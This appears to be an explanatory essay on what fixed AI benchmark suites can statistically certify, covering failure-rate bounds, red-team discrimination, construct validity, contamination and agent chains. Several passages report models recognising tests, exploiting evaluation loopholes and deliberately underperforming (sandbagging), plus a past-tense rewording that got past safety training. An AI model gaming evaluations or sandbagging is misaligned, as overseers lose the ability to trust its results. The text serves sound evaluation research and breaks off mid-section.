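# What fixed benchmark suites can and cannot certify about AI system behaviour

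## Fixed suites, and what it means to certify a behaviour

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a standard set of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Many research groups run the same benchmark on many systems so that they can compare the results. The practice comes from computer science, where engineers have long compared machines and programs this way, and for most of its history it was used to show how capable a system was. Developers now also use benchmarks to argue that a system is safe to release. That argument requires more from a test than a ranking does, because it concerns what the system will do later, on inputs nobody has tried.

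Most benchmarks are fixed suites, meaning that the evaluator sets the test items, scoring rules and run limits before testing the system. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks the designers had defined beforehand, for instance with a set list of prompts meant to persuade a model to give harmful advice.

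### From a run to a score

A suite has five parts: items, a harness, a call limit, a scorer and a pass mark. The items are the questions or tasks. The harness is the software that gives the model the items and tools such as a web browser or a payment system, and enforces the call limit. A call is one run of the model from an input to an output. A question-and-answer suite needs one call per item, but a longer task may need hundreds, so the evaluator sets a limit. The scorer marks the record of each attempt at an item, and may be an answer key, a program that inspects files, a human reader or another language model. The pass mark is the score at which the evaluator declares a pass.

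In a run, the harness loads an item and sends it to the model. If the model outputs a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model stops or reaches the call limit. The scorer then gives the record a mark, which is 1 or 0 in most suites. For n items with marks s₁ to sₙ, the score is (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of their 210 benchmarks reduce safety to this kind of pass-fail proportion. A clean result is a run in which the scorer finds no failures.

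Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a test score is a property of the whole evaluation setup, since changing the scoring rule or the sampling changes the score even when the model stays the same. Run limits can have a large effect. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists what developers disclose about their tests, including flexible limits on tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and "pass@5" results, which count an item as solved if any one of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves an item three times in ten, with independent attempts, scores 30% on it under a one-attempt rule and 83% under pass@5.

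It also matters whether a suite counts prompts or responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an older Anthropic language model. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Anthropic didn't report how many of those responses met that description. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the relevant figure for deployment because users receive individual responses.

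People use benchmark scores to measure, predict and certify. Measurement is the most modest use, since the score only describes what happened on these items, in this harness, under this limit. Prediction uses the score to estimate how the system will do on other inputs, and it works to the extent that those inputs resemble the items. Certification supports a claim about behaviour beyond the cases tested, to a stated standard of evidence. A forecaster can be useful despite occasional errors, but a certifier has to name the claim and the standard, which somebody else then relies on, perhaps by giving the system access to a bank account.

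Kaur sets three conditions for inferring deployment behaviour from a test. The sample must be large enough to separate signal from noise, the test inputs must represent those the system will receive in deployment, and a pass must reflect a lasting property of the model rather than practice on the test prompts. A measurement can be accurate even when all three conditions fail. Certifying one model also differs from ranking two. Kaur notes that a suite too small to show that one model fails half as often as another can still put a useful ceiling on a single model's failure rate.

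### The purchasing agent

A company might let an AI system do its purchasing. The agent, a language model in a harness that calls it repeatedly, reads invoices, keeps notes, asks managers for approval and sends payments. The agent must never pay a supplier that nobody has approved.

To make that rule exact, we first define the state as everything the next model call depends on. For the purchasing agent, this is the conversation so far, the agent's notes file, the inbox, the ledger of payments, and a register of approved suppliers that only managers can write to. In the start state, the notes and ledger are empty and the register holds, say, three names.

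The step relation is the set of pairs of states (x, y) such that one model call can lead from x to y. For example, if the model in state x can write "Northfield Ltd looks fine" in its notes, then the relation contains (x, y), where y is x with that line added to the notes and a longer conversation. A single x usually has many such y, because language models pick their words partly at random and the tools can return different things. A manager may say yes or no, or a new invoice may arrive.

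A state is forbidden if the ledger shows a payment to a supplier who is not on the register. If a manager approves the supplier an hour later, the agent has still been in a forbidden state. A chain is a sequence of model calls in which each output becomes part of a later input. The company's rule is that no chain of any length leads from the start state to a forbidden one. Whether such a chain exists is a reachability question in computer science.

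A fixed suite for this agent might have 400 items, each a start state with a different inbox. The harness contains a simulated bank and stops after 50 calls. The scorer compares the ledger with the register, and the pass mark is zero forbidden payments. Suppose the agent passes.

### Five kinds of claim

What the company may conclude depends on which claim it has in mind. There are five kinds:

- Occurrence: this output can occur. The agent can pay Northfield Ltd without approval.
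- Rate: failures occur at a rate below p. Of the invoices that this company receives, fewer than one in a thousand ends in a forbidden payment.
- Single response: no single response fails. No input makes the agent order a payment that the text in front of it shows to be unapproved.
- Chain: no chain of any length reaches a forbidden state. This is the company's actual rule.
- Composition: the claim still holds when the system is joined to others. The rule survives when the company connects the agent to a supplier's sales agent, or to a program that tidies its notes.

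The single-response claim can be true when the chain claim is false. A scorer for single responses checks one output against one input. If the agent's notes wrongly list Northfield as approved, a payment to Northfield is consistent with the input, but the company still loses its money.

One example proves an occurrence claim, because the claim is only that something exists. If the agent pays Northfield without approval once, then it can do so, even if it passes every later run. The same payment refutes the chain claim, because the calls that led up to it are a counterexample. A pass can't prove the single-response claim or the chain claim, because they cover all inputs and all chains, and a pass shows only that one of these did no harm on one occasion.

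The suite has 400 items, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5000 possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. The model could fail on any of the untried inputs without contradicting a single pass. The gap is worse for chains of calls, because they have no maximum length and a harness that stops after 50 calls never runs the 51st. Even the results on the 400 items are slightly uncertain, because the model might answer differently on a second run.

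So no number of passes proves either claim without some further fact. If the agent could receive only 400 different inputs, and always gave the same answer to the same input, passing all 400 would prove the single-response claim. If the real bank connection rejects every payee who is missing from the register, the company can establish the chain claim from how the software works, with hardly any testing of the model.

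Failures also need careful interpretation, because a scorer can raise a false alarm and an imitation bank can lack a check that the real one has. An observed failure therefore proves something only about the arrangement that the evaluator tested. Kaur calculates that if a procedure reports a false failure with probability ε, a reproduced failure favours "this model can produce the output" over "it cannot" by a factor of 1/ε, or 100 to 1 for an error rate of one per cent. For a rare output, a clean result leaves that ratio close to 1 however many items the suite has.

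One failure does not refute a rate claim. An agent that fails on one invoice in a thousand will still fail at least one item in a suite of 400 independent items about a third of the time. Passing every item in a large enough suite of independent items does support a rate claim, and the evaluator can calculate how strongly. Testing the agent alone does little to confirm or refute a composition claim, because another component may block a bad payment or cause one.

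### Certification in practice

The European Union's AI Act is a good example of what people want from certification. It requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health, security and fundamental rights. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice prepared by independent experts. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. New models have had to comply with the underlying rules since August 2025, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement.

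The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls for a reasoned case that includes test results. Signatories define measurable risk tiers and decide whether a model's risks are acceptable, with a safety margin in case the tests missed some of the model's capabilities. Before release, they give the EU's AI Office a detailed justification and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. They also describe how they scored each relevant evaluation and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Signatories may use benchmarks, among other methods, but must also run open-ended tests to look for unexpected behaviour. To move from measuring to certifying, they need what the chapter calls "external validity", which means that results can stand in for behaviour outside the test environment.

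Benchmark scores matter most in practice in an appendix on "similarly safe or safer" models. If a new model qualifies, its provider can go without independent external evaluators for the risk in question. One of the three conditions is that the new model scores no higher than an accepted reference model, within a negligible margin, on relevant lightweight benchmarks. A low score is reassuring here because it suggests that the new model has no additional dangerous ability. The chapter only partly addresses composition claims, since it covers models and excludes AI systems, though signatories should consider the software that others may foreseeably build a model into.

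In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) counted how many questions in popular benchmarks test the behaviours that the Code lists. From the benchmarks that five large developers report in their public documentation, they chose five with some bearing on the Code's list. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert-written questions, for a total of 194,955 questions. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 with the capabilities and propensities (behavioural tendencies) that each question tests. Three language models then labelled the same sample. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed best with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and the researchers used it to label the whole collection. The table gives a selection of the counts; one question can fall under several headings.

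| Capability or propensity in the Code | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
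| Automated AI research | 0 |
| Colluding with other AI systems | 0 |

The large counts overstate the benchmarks' coverage. Most of the hallucination count comes from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, where the labelling model treated ordinary wrong answers as hallucinations. The zeros seem more reliable, but they apply only to six question-and-answer collections. Prandi and colleagues left out coding benchmarks, and they acknowledge that companies also commission specialised, often confidential tests from outside evaluators. Their list has 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, while the final Code's has 14 and 10. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, likewise describes safety benchmarks for systemic risks as still in development.

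Someone could write the missing questions fairly quickly, which would give evaluators something to measure. But a model would probably need many calls to evade oversight or copy itself to another machine, so "it will never do this" is a claim about a chain of calls. A thousand new questions with one response each would add little evidence for that claim.

Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, calls benchmark performance "highly unsuitable as a metric for generalisable competence over cognitive tasks". Kaur maintains that safety benchmarks are "informative about a specific and computable set of propositions", and wants evaluators to state those propositions. The two views are compatible, because Fodor is writing about broad competence and Kaur about how often a model produces a defined kind of harm.

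## What a score supports about single responses

A clean result supports a claim about the model's failure rate better than it supports any other claim that goes beyond the cases tested. If the suite's n items are drawn independently from a population of inputs, a model that fails on a share p of that population passes every item with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. On 520 items, a model that fails on one input in a hundred gets a clean result 0.5% of the time, while one that fails on one input in a thousand gets a clean result 59% of the time.

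The calculations are the same whether an item takes one call or fifty, as long as it gets a single mark at the end. The results are easiest to interpret when each item calls for one response, because errors in a longer task can build up from call to call.

### The rule of three

After a test, the evaluator knows the result and wants to know p. The usual method is to ask which failure rates would have made a clean result unlikely, where "unlikely" means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

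p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 0 failures in 520 items, the limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. When there are no failures, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. For 520 items, this gives 0.58%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur traces it to an article that Hanley and Lippman-Hand published in a medical journal in 1983. The limit can also be calculated when there are failures. One failure in 520 items raises it to about 0.9%, which may still be low enough for the purpose.

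For the purchasing agent, 400 clean items give a limit of 0.75%. To show that fewer than one invoice in a thousand ends in a forbidden payment, the company needs 2,995 clean items.

The 95% means that an evaluator who follows this procedure will set the limit too low at most one time in twenty, whatever the model's true failure rate is. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular model's failure rate is below the limit. To calculate that probability, the evaluator also has to state how likely a high failure rate seemed before the test.

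### How far a clean result should move belief

Kaur's method starts from such a prior belief and compares two hypotheses. Under the first, the model poses an elevated risk and fails at rate p. Under the second, its risk is acceptable and it fails at the lower rate rp, where r is a number between 0 and 1. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, since safety reports commonly claim to have halved a failure rate. For a clean result on n independent items, the likelihood ratio is

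Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

The top of the fraction gives the chance of a clean result if the risk is elevated, and the bottom gives the chance if it is acceptable. Multiplying the prior odds of elevated risk by Λ₀ gives the odds after a clean result. Kaur also expresses the evidence in bits, as the absolute value of log₂ Λ₀, so one bit halves or doubles the odds.

Suppose that p is 1% and the suite has 520 items. Then Λ₀ is (0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰, or about 0.073, so a clean result provides 3.78 bits of evidence against elevated risk. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before seeing that result should then give elevated risk a probability of about 7%. But if p is 0.001%, Λ₀ is 0.997 and a clean result provides 0.004 bits. The same person should move only from 50% to 49.9%, because a clean result was almost certain under either hypothesis.

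The table shows how quickly the evidence weakens as failures become rarer. False certification here means that a model with failure rate p passes every item.

| Failure rate p | False certification with 520 items | Evidence from a clean result on 520 items | Items needed to keep false certification below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.78 bits | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 0.375 bits | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 0.038 bits | 29,956 |
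| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.004 bits | 299,572 |

An evaluator can also use the likelihood ratio to plan a test. If a clean result must multiply the odds of elevated risk by a factor τ, the test needs at least ln τ / ln[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)] items, which is roughly −ln τ / [p(1 − r)] when failures are rare. Kaur derives τ from how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. A regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds, needs τ = 0.01. With r = 0.5, the test then needs 915 items for a 1% failure rate and 92,097 for a 0.01% rate.

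Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can move belief within a fixed budget. Suppose that the budget covers 100,000 items and the evaluator asks only that a clean result halve the odds. No suite within the budget can do this for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000. Under the regulator's hundredfold standard, that threshold rises to about 9 in 100,000. Even setting r to zero, so that the alternative is a model that never fails, only doubles the evidence from each item.

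Nobody has measured the true rates of catastrophic behaviours well, so Kaur does not say that any particular one falls below the boundary. Kaur concludes only that if a behaviour is that rare, evaluators should stop building larger suites for it and look for another kind of evidence. They could also use a stricter scorer. Since p is the failure rate under the scoring rule in use, counting borderline outputs as failures will raise p and may lift the behaviour above the boundary. But the suite then certifies a claim about borderline outputs, and someone has to argue that these are a good guide to the serious ones.

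### When one failure outweighs a clean result

A single failure in n items has a likelihood ratio too:

Λ₁ = (1/r)[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ⁻¹

With 520 items, r at 0.5 and p at 0.1%, this comes to 1.54, or 0.625 bits in favour of elevated risk. The failure is stronger evidence than a clean result on the same suite, which would have given 0.375 bits in favour of acceptable risk. Kaur calls the rate at which the two are equally strong the crossing rate. It is approximately ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)], which is 0.133% for 520 items. At lower rates, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean result, and the gap widens as p falls because the evidence from the failure approaches one bit while the evidence from the clean result approaches zero. Larger suites have lower crossing rates, and with 100,000 items the rate is about 0.0007%.

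At higher failure rates, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure. Kaur calculates that it carries 1.4 times as much evidence at a 1% failure rate, and presents this as a corrective to people who dismiss benchmarks. The comparison is less surprising than it sounds, because at that rate an elevated-risk model should fail about five of the 520 items and an acceptable one two or three, so a single failure also suggests that the model is acceptable. As Kaur also points out, a single failure switches from indicating elevated risk to indicating acceptable risk at twice the crossing rate, or 0.27% for this suite. A clean result therefore outweighs a single failure that indicates elevated risk only when p lies between 0.13% and 0.27%.

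These comparisons apply only to rate claims, since one genuine failure is enough to refute a claim of "never".

### Tests that adapt to the model

A fixed suite sends the same prompts whatever the model does. Red teamers, who deliberately try to make a model misbehave, usually choose each prompt in the light of the last response. Kaur extends the calculation to them by replacing the two failure rates. Let q₁ be the probability that the whole procedure draws a failure from an elevated-risk model, and q₀ the probability that it draws one from an acceptable model. If n independent repetitions all come up clean, the likelihood ratio is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. Each repetition contributes

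κ = |log₂[(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]|

bits of evidence. Kaur calls κ the discrimination of the procedure.

If a red team breaks 90% of elevated-risk models and 10% of acceptable ones, one clean campaign, in which it fails to break the model, gives 3.17 bits. A passive suite would need about 4,400 prompts to match that at a failure rate of 0.1%. If the team instead breaks 90% of both kinds, its discrimination is zero, because a clean campaign is equally likely with either. A team that breaks 90% of elevated-risk models and 85% of acceptable ones gets 2.92 bits from five clean campaigns, less than the first team gets from one. Kaur chose these values to illustrate the formula, and they don't describe any real team. They show that an attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, isn't enough to judge a procedure, because it corresponds to q₁, the rate for elevated-risk models, and leaves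 out q₀, the rate for acceptable ones.

The method is easy to misuse by miscounting trials. A tester who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the previous response, has run only one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different tester or random seed and no shared notes. To estimate q₁, the evaluator has to try the procedure on a model that definitely has the dangerous ability. Kaur notes that developers often build such models but almost never publish the result of this check. The other probability, q₀, is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

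### Eight suites at assumed failure rates

Kaur applied these formulas to eight widely used suites of 250 to 2,100 items. Seven have the 299 items needed to keep the chance of false certification below 5% at a failure rate of 1%. None is large enough at a failure rate of 0.1%, where a model would pass all 2,100 items of the largest suite 12% of the time.

The suites are worse at comparing models. If one model fails on 1% of inputs and another on 0.5%, the chance that a suite detects the difference ranges from 15% to 59%. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,679 prompts for each model. This matters when a developer claims, based on a few hundred prompts, that a new version is twice as safe as the last.

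Kaur took only the number of items from the suites, assumed the failure rates, and applied the same rates to every suite, although what counts as a failure differs between suites. The 250 prompts from XSTest are harmless requests that a model should not refuse, while SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions. The audit therefore shows what suites of these sizes could establish if their items were suitable. It does not rank the suites by quality.

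### Clustered items

All of these figures assume independent items, but benchmark designers rarely write them that way. They often reword a modest number of templates, so a model that passes one version will probably pass the others. Fodor cites Siska and colleagues, who found that models' results on prompts from the same benchmark are often highly correlated, partly because the prompts have similar meanings.

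Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of items in a family and ρ measures how closely results within a family agree, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (perfectly). Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose the company's 400 test inboxes came from 16 templates with 25 versions each. Even if ρ is only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, and the 400 items are worth about 118 independent items. The upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.75% to roughly 2.5%. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into the formula for independent items is a rough method, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from family to family. Under both methods, clustering makes a clean result weaker evidence.

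Readers can rarely make the correction themselves. In a preliminary review of nine developer documents, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both failures and trials, and none of the documents stated how strongly the results were correlated.

### Test inputs and real inputs

The upper limit applies to the kind of inputs the suite samples. Kaur gives an extreme case where the model fails only on a certain class of inputs, which the suite almost never includes and users almost always send. The model is then nearly certain to get a clean result on the suite and to fail in use. Without some assumption that connects test inputs to real ones, a clean result puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment.

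Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, two suites of harmful requests, with 9,089 queries that people had sent to chatbots. The benchmark prompts were more similar to each other (0.18 on one measure of text similarity) than to the real queries (0.057). A second measure gave almost the same result. The comparison covers only ordinary use. The benchmark prompts might resemble what real attackers write, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of attackers' prompts to check this against.

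Even when test prompts are realistic, their proportions may not match those of real queries. For each category, Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of test prompts that a model fails to refuse by the category's share of real queries. They apply this to Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, which refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 84.8% of those about sexual content. In a collection of real conversations, self-harm accounted for 0.05% of queries and sexual content for 5.93%. By their formula, the model would answer a self-harm request about once in 90,000 queries and a request for sexual content about once in 110. (The paper prints a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't follow from its own inputs.) Sexual content therefore has about seven times the rate of unrefused prompts but about 800 times the estimated exposure. These estimates assume that the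 model refuses real requests as often as it refuses test prompts.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between how a system performs in tests before release and how it performs in the world. Drawing on more than 100 experts, they conclude that benchmark performance alone doesn't reliably predict real-world behaviour. In one study they cite, researchers further trained language models to sound warm. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were still similar to those of more reliable models, so a developer who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the change.

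The gap can also arise because a model detects that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They also describe experiments in which models deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. These findings show that the problem exists, but most of the evidence comes from experiments, and Bengio and colleagues caution that the behaviour may not carry over to deployment.

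Test recognition is worse for certification than ordinary unrepresentative sampling. A model that recognises tests has one failure rate on inputs that look like tests and another on the rest, and a clean result limits only the first. Adding items doesn't help if they look like tests too. Kaur adds that if a model works out that it is being tested and then adopts one strategy for the whole run, all its responses follow from that single decision. The responses can then provide no more information about the model than the decision does, so a thousand items may be little more informative than one.

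Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately gives wrong answers, particularly undermines suites on which a low score is meant to reassure. The EU code's comparison for "similarly safe or safer" models relies partly on such suites. Random sampling error can shift that comparison in either direction, but sandbagging always shifts it towards a pass.

### What the items measure

A suite can have independent, realistic items and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists, who also use test questions to measure properties that nobody can observe directly, such as personality traits, call this a problem of construct validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that construct validity concerns whether a measurement accurately reflects what it is intended to measure. For a mathematics benchmark, the question is whether a high score reflects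 mathematical ability or something else, such as memorised answers.

Agreement among several mathematics benchmarks isn't enough to show that they measure mathematical ability, because larger models do better on almost everything and their scores rise together even on tests that have little in common. When Kearns applied the standard statistical method from psychology to a large collection of public leaderboard results, it produced one dominant factor, which appeared to represent model size. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences abilities, abilities influence scores, and scores also contain measurement error. This predicted results on benchmarks left out of the analysis more accurately than a rival method that ignores measurement error.

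Safety suites are usually meant to measure harm, but a set of prompts can measure only a proxy for it. Yu and colleagues note that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm a model does. Only 36 of their 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels in a principled way, for example with earlier research or industry standards. In benchmarks without severity levels, a rude reply and a usable recipe for poison can each lose one mark.

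Of the 210 benchmarks in their review, the large majority test risks defined in advance, 33 search for new examples of partly understood risks, and only two are designed to find behaviour that nobody anticipated. A third of the 210 state which risks they don't cover. Without that statement, a reader can easily mistake a clean result on jailbreak prompts (inputs written to get around a model's safety training) for a clean result on safety overall.

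A model can also learn to refuse the wording of a request rather than its substance. Bengio and colleagues mention research in which putting a harmful request into the past tense was enough to get past a model's safety training. A suite that contained only present-tense requests would have recorded a refusal each time. Those refusals would have been real, but they would not have shown the lasting property that a certifier needs.

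Two audits of coding benchmarks show how validity can decline even in a carefully made suite. SWE-bench Verified takes its tasks from the history of real software projects, and the model has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests. For more than a year, developers reported their scores whenever they released a new model. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that they stop reporting scores on it. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the suite caused the remaining failures. It audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of those had flawed tests that rejected working solutions.

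At least 16% of the whole suite had flawed tests, by multiplication. The best model was failing 19% of the suite, so faulty marking could account for many of its failures.

The second fault was contamination, meaning that a model has seen test items or their answers in training. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory. It adds that OpenAI may have had a strategic interest, since a contaminated benchmark can make rival models look better. That is a reason to want independent confirmation, although OpenAI's own model was one of the three.

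Flawed tests lower a score and contamination raises it. These errors don't reliably cancel out, and nobody can tell from the final percentage how large either one is.

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which is newer and has longer, more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then also audited this suite and judged about 30% of its tasks to be broken. If the same share of the public tasks is broken, only about 70% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must be passing some broken ones. Those passes might come from tests that are too lenient, from memory, or from luck, none of which is the skill the suite was built to measure.

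A certificate based on a public suite needs a date, because each new model may have trained on the suite's items or on discussions of them. A score that was informative about one model may be much less informative about its successor. Evaluators can keep items secret or replace them, but either makes scores somewhat harder to compare.

### Predicting success on unseen tasks

Fodor objects to inferring a general ability from any benchmark score, so better items would not satisfy him. Developers choose architectures, training data and settings with the benchmarks in mind, so the scores become targets and lose some of their value as measures. The history of chess programs also suggests that a machine can do a task without the intelligence a person would need for it, though benchmark designers tend to assume otherwise.

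Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on logical deduction puzzles generated by one program. BERT then solved new puzzles from the same program almost perfectly. On puzzles from a second program, its accuracy fell sharply, to near chance on the harder ones, even though both programs drew on the same set of possible puzzles and people could not tell their puzzles apart. BERT had picked up statistical quirks of the first program and had not learned to deduce. Its high score was misleading even though the test items were new, plentiful and from the same source as the training data.

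Other evidence in Fodor's paper is more mixed. When researchers changed the names and numbers in a set of arithmetic questions, models lost between 1 and 9 percentage points, which suggests some memorisation, but they kept most of their ability. Adding an irrelevant statement to the questions lowered scores by up to 65 points in some models and by 17 points in o1-preview, a model trained to reason step by step. Fodor wrote in February 2025, when such reasoning models were too new for much independent research, and he doubted mainly on theoretical grounds that they would generalise better. His evidence shows that scores can fail to carry over to new tasks, but not how often they fail or whether anybody can predict it. The strongest evidence on those two questions is more favourable to benchmarks.

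That evidence comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues' *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Nature, 2026). Their method, ADeLe, rates how much each test item demands of various abilities. It uses 18 rubrics, each with a scale from 0 to 5 and above. Most cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, or areas of knowledge such as the social sciences. A few cover other sources of difficulty, such as how unusual a question is. The language model GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed closely with the consensus that five people reached on a sample of items.

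They then ran 15 language models on the items and plotted each model's success rate against the demand level on each scale. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time. One of the 15, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, has an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning. Typical items in GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, are at demand level 2, and the model solves 90.5% of them. Items in OlymMATH Hard are around level 4 and sometimes 5, and it solves 13.3%. Both benchmarks are presented as tests of mathematical reasoning, and the difference in demand reconciles the two scores.

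Zhou and colleagues trained a statistical model for each language model to predict its success on individual items from the demand ratings alone. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that the predictor rates an item the language model got right as a more likely success than one it got wrong. A coin toss scores 0.5, and so does a benchmark average, because it gives every item the same chance. The ADeLe predictors averaged 0.84 on new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks left out of training, and 0.75 on benchmarks left out of training. A fine-tuned language model that read the full text of each question did equally well on familiar tasks but scored 0.79 on new tasks.

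This is good evidence against the strong reading of Fodor's case. If models had learned only the quirks of each benchmark, their results on some benchmarks would not help predict individual successes on others. But the predictions depended on discarding the usual score, and the ADeLe results support Fodor's criticism of that score. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each benchmark has a good spread of difficulty in the abilities it is meant to test and makes low demands on all others. None fully met both conditions. MedCalcBench, which is meant to test medical calculation, depends mostly on whether a model can pick out the relevant details in a long text. A later account by the ADeLe Team gives 14 benchmarks a validity percentage, and nine of them get zero. Those percentages depend on thresholds that the researchers chose, and looser thresholds would raise them.

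The method has limits. An AUROC of 0.75 means that, given one response the model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor ranks them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. The held-out test data also came from benchmarks, mostly from around 2024. The battery has very few items at the highest level, so it can't measure the strongest models well. It covers only language models answering questions, and the ADeLe Team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it released the first version in March 2025.

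For certification, the calibration of the predictions matters at least as much as their ranking. On held-back benchmarks, the predicted chances of success differed from the observed success rates by about 4 percentage points on average. That would be accurate enough to decide which of two models should answer a customer's question. But the company with the purchasing agent wants to show that the failure rate is below 0.1%, and an error of 4 points is forty times that limit.

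ADeLe also measures what a model can do, while many safety claims concern what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which uses ADeLe's rubrics in work on measuring such tendencies, describes a demand profile as what a fully competent solver needs to answer correctly. Comparing a supplier's name with a register demands very little, and any recent model would have far more ability than it needs. An agent that pays Northfield without approval may be able to check the register and still not do it.

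## When each model call feeds the next

Suppose that the purchasing agent makes a mistake on one call in a thousand. If e is the error rate and every call is independent of the others, the chance of getting through n calls without a mistake is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate per call, e, is 0.1%, the agent completes 50 calls without a mistake 95.1% of the time. A busy month of invoices could easily take 1,000 calls, and the agent completes that many without a mistake only 36.8% of the time.

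For a 95% chance of getting through 1,000 calls, e must be at most 0.005%, or about one call in 19,500. By the rule of three, an evaluator needs roughly 58,400 independent items with no errors to show that. The number of items needed grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

| Calls in the chain | Highest error rate that gives 95% success | Clean single-call items needed to show it |
|---|---|---|
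| 1 | 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 50 | 1 in 975 | 2,920 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 19,500 | 58,400 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 195,000 | 584,000 |

If each of the company's 400 items tested a single call, a clean result would put an upper bound of 0.75% on e. An agent with that error rate would complete 1,000 calls without a mistake about once in 1,800 attempts. The agent's error rate is probably much lower, but the suite can't rule out 0.75%.

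The evaluator could also run whole chains. If 59 independent chains of 1,000 calls all finish without an error, they support the same claim, and they use 59,000 calls, almost exactly as many as the single-call test needs under the formula. The whole-chain test doesn't rely on the formula, so the calls within a chain can depend on each other in any way, as long as the chains are independent of one another and resemble the real ones. Single-call items are easier to run in parallel, and a failure shows which input caused it, but an evaluator who uses them has to argue that the model errs as rarely in the middle of a chain as it does on the suite.

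### The states that a chain visits

The exact chance of a chain without mistakes is

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − eₙ)

where eₜ is the chance that call t goes wrong if all the earlier calls went right. This reduces to (1 − e)ⁿ only if the error rate is the same at every call. A single-call suite estimates the error rate on states that its designers wrote. The company's items all start with an empty notes file. By call 300, the agent is working from notes and a conversation that it largely wrote itself, and nothing in a suite of single calls looks like that.

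In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) measured how accuracy changes along a chain of model calls. They gave language models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning, so a failure meant the model couldn't keep carrying out a simple instruction.

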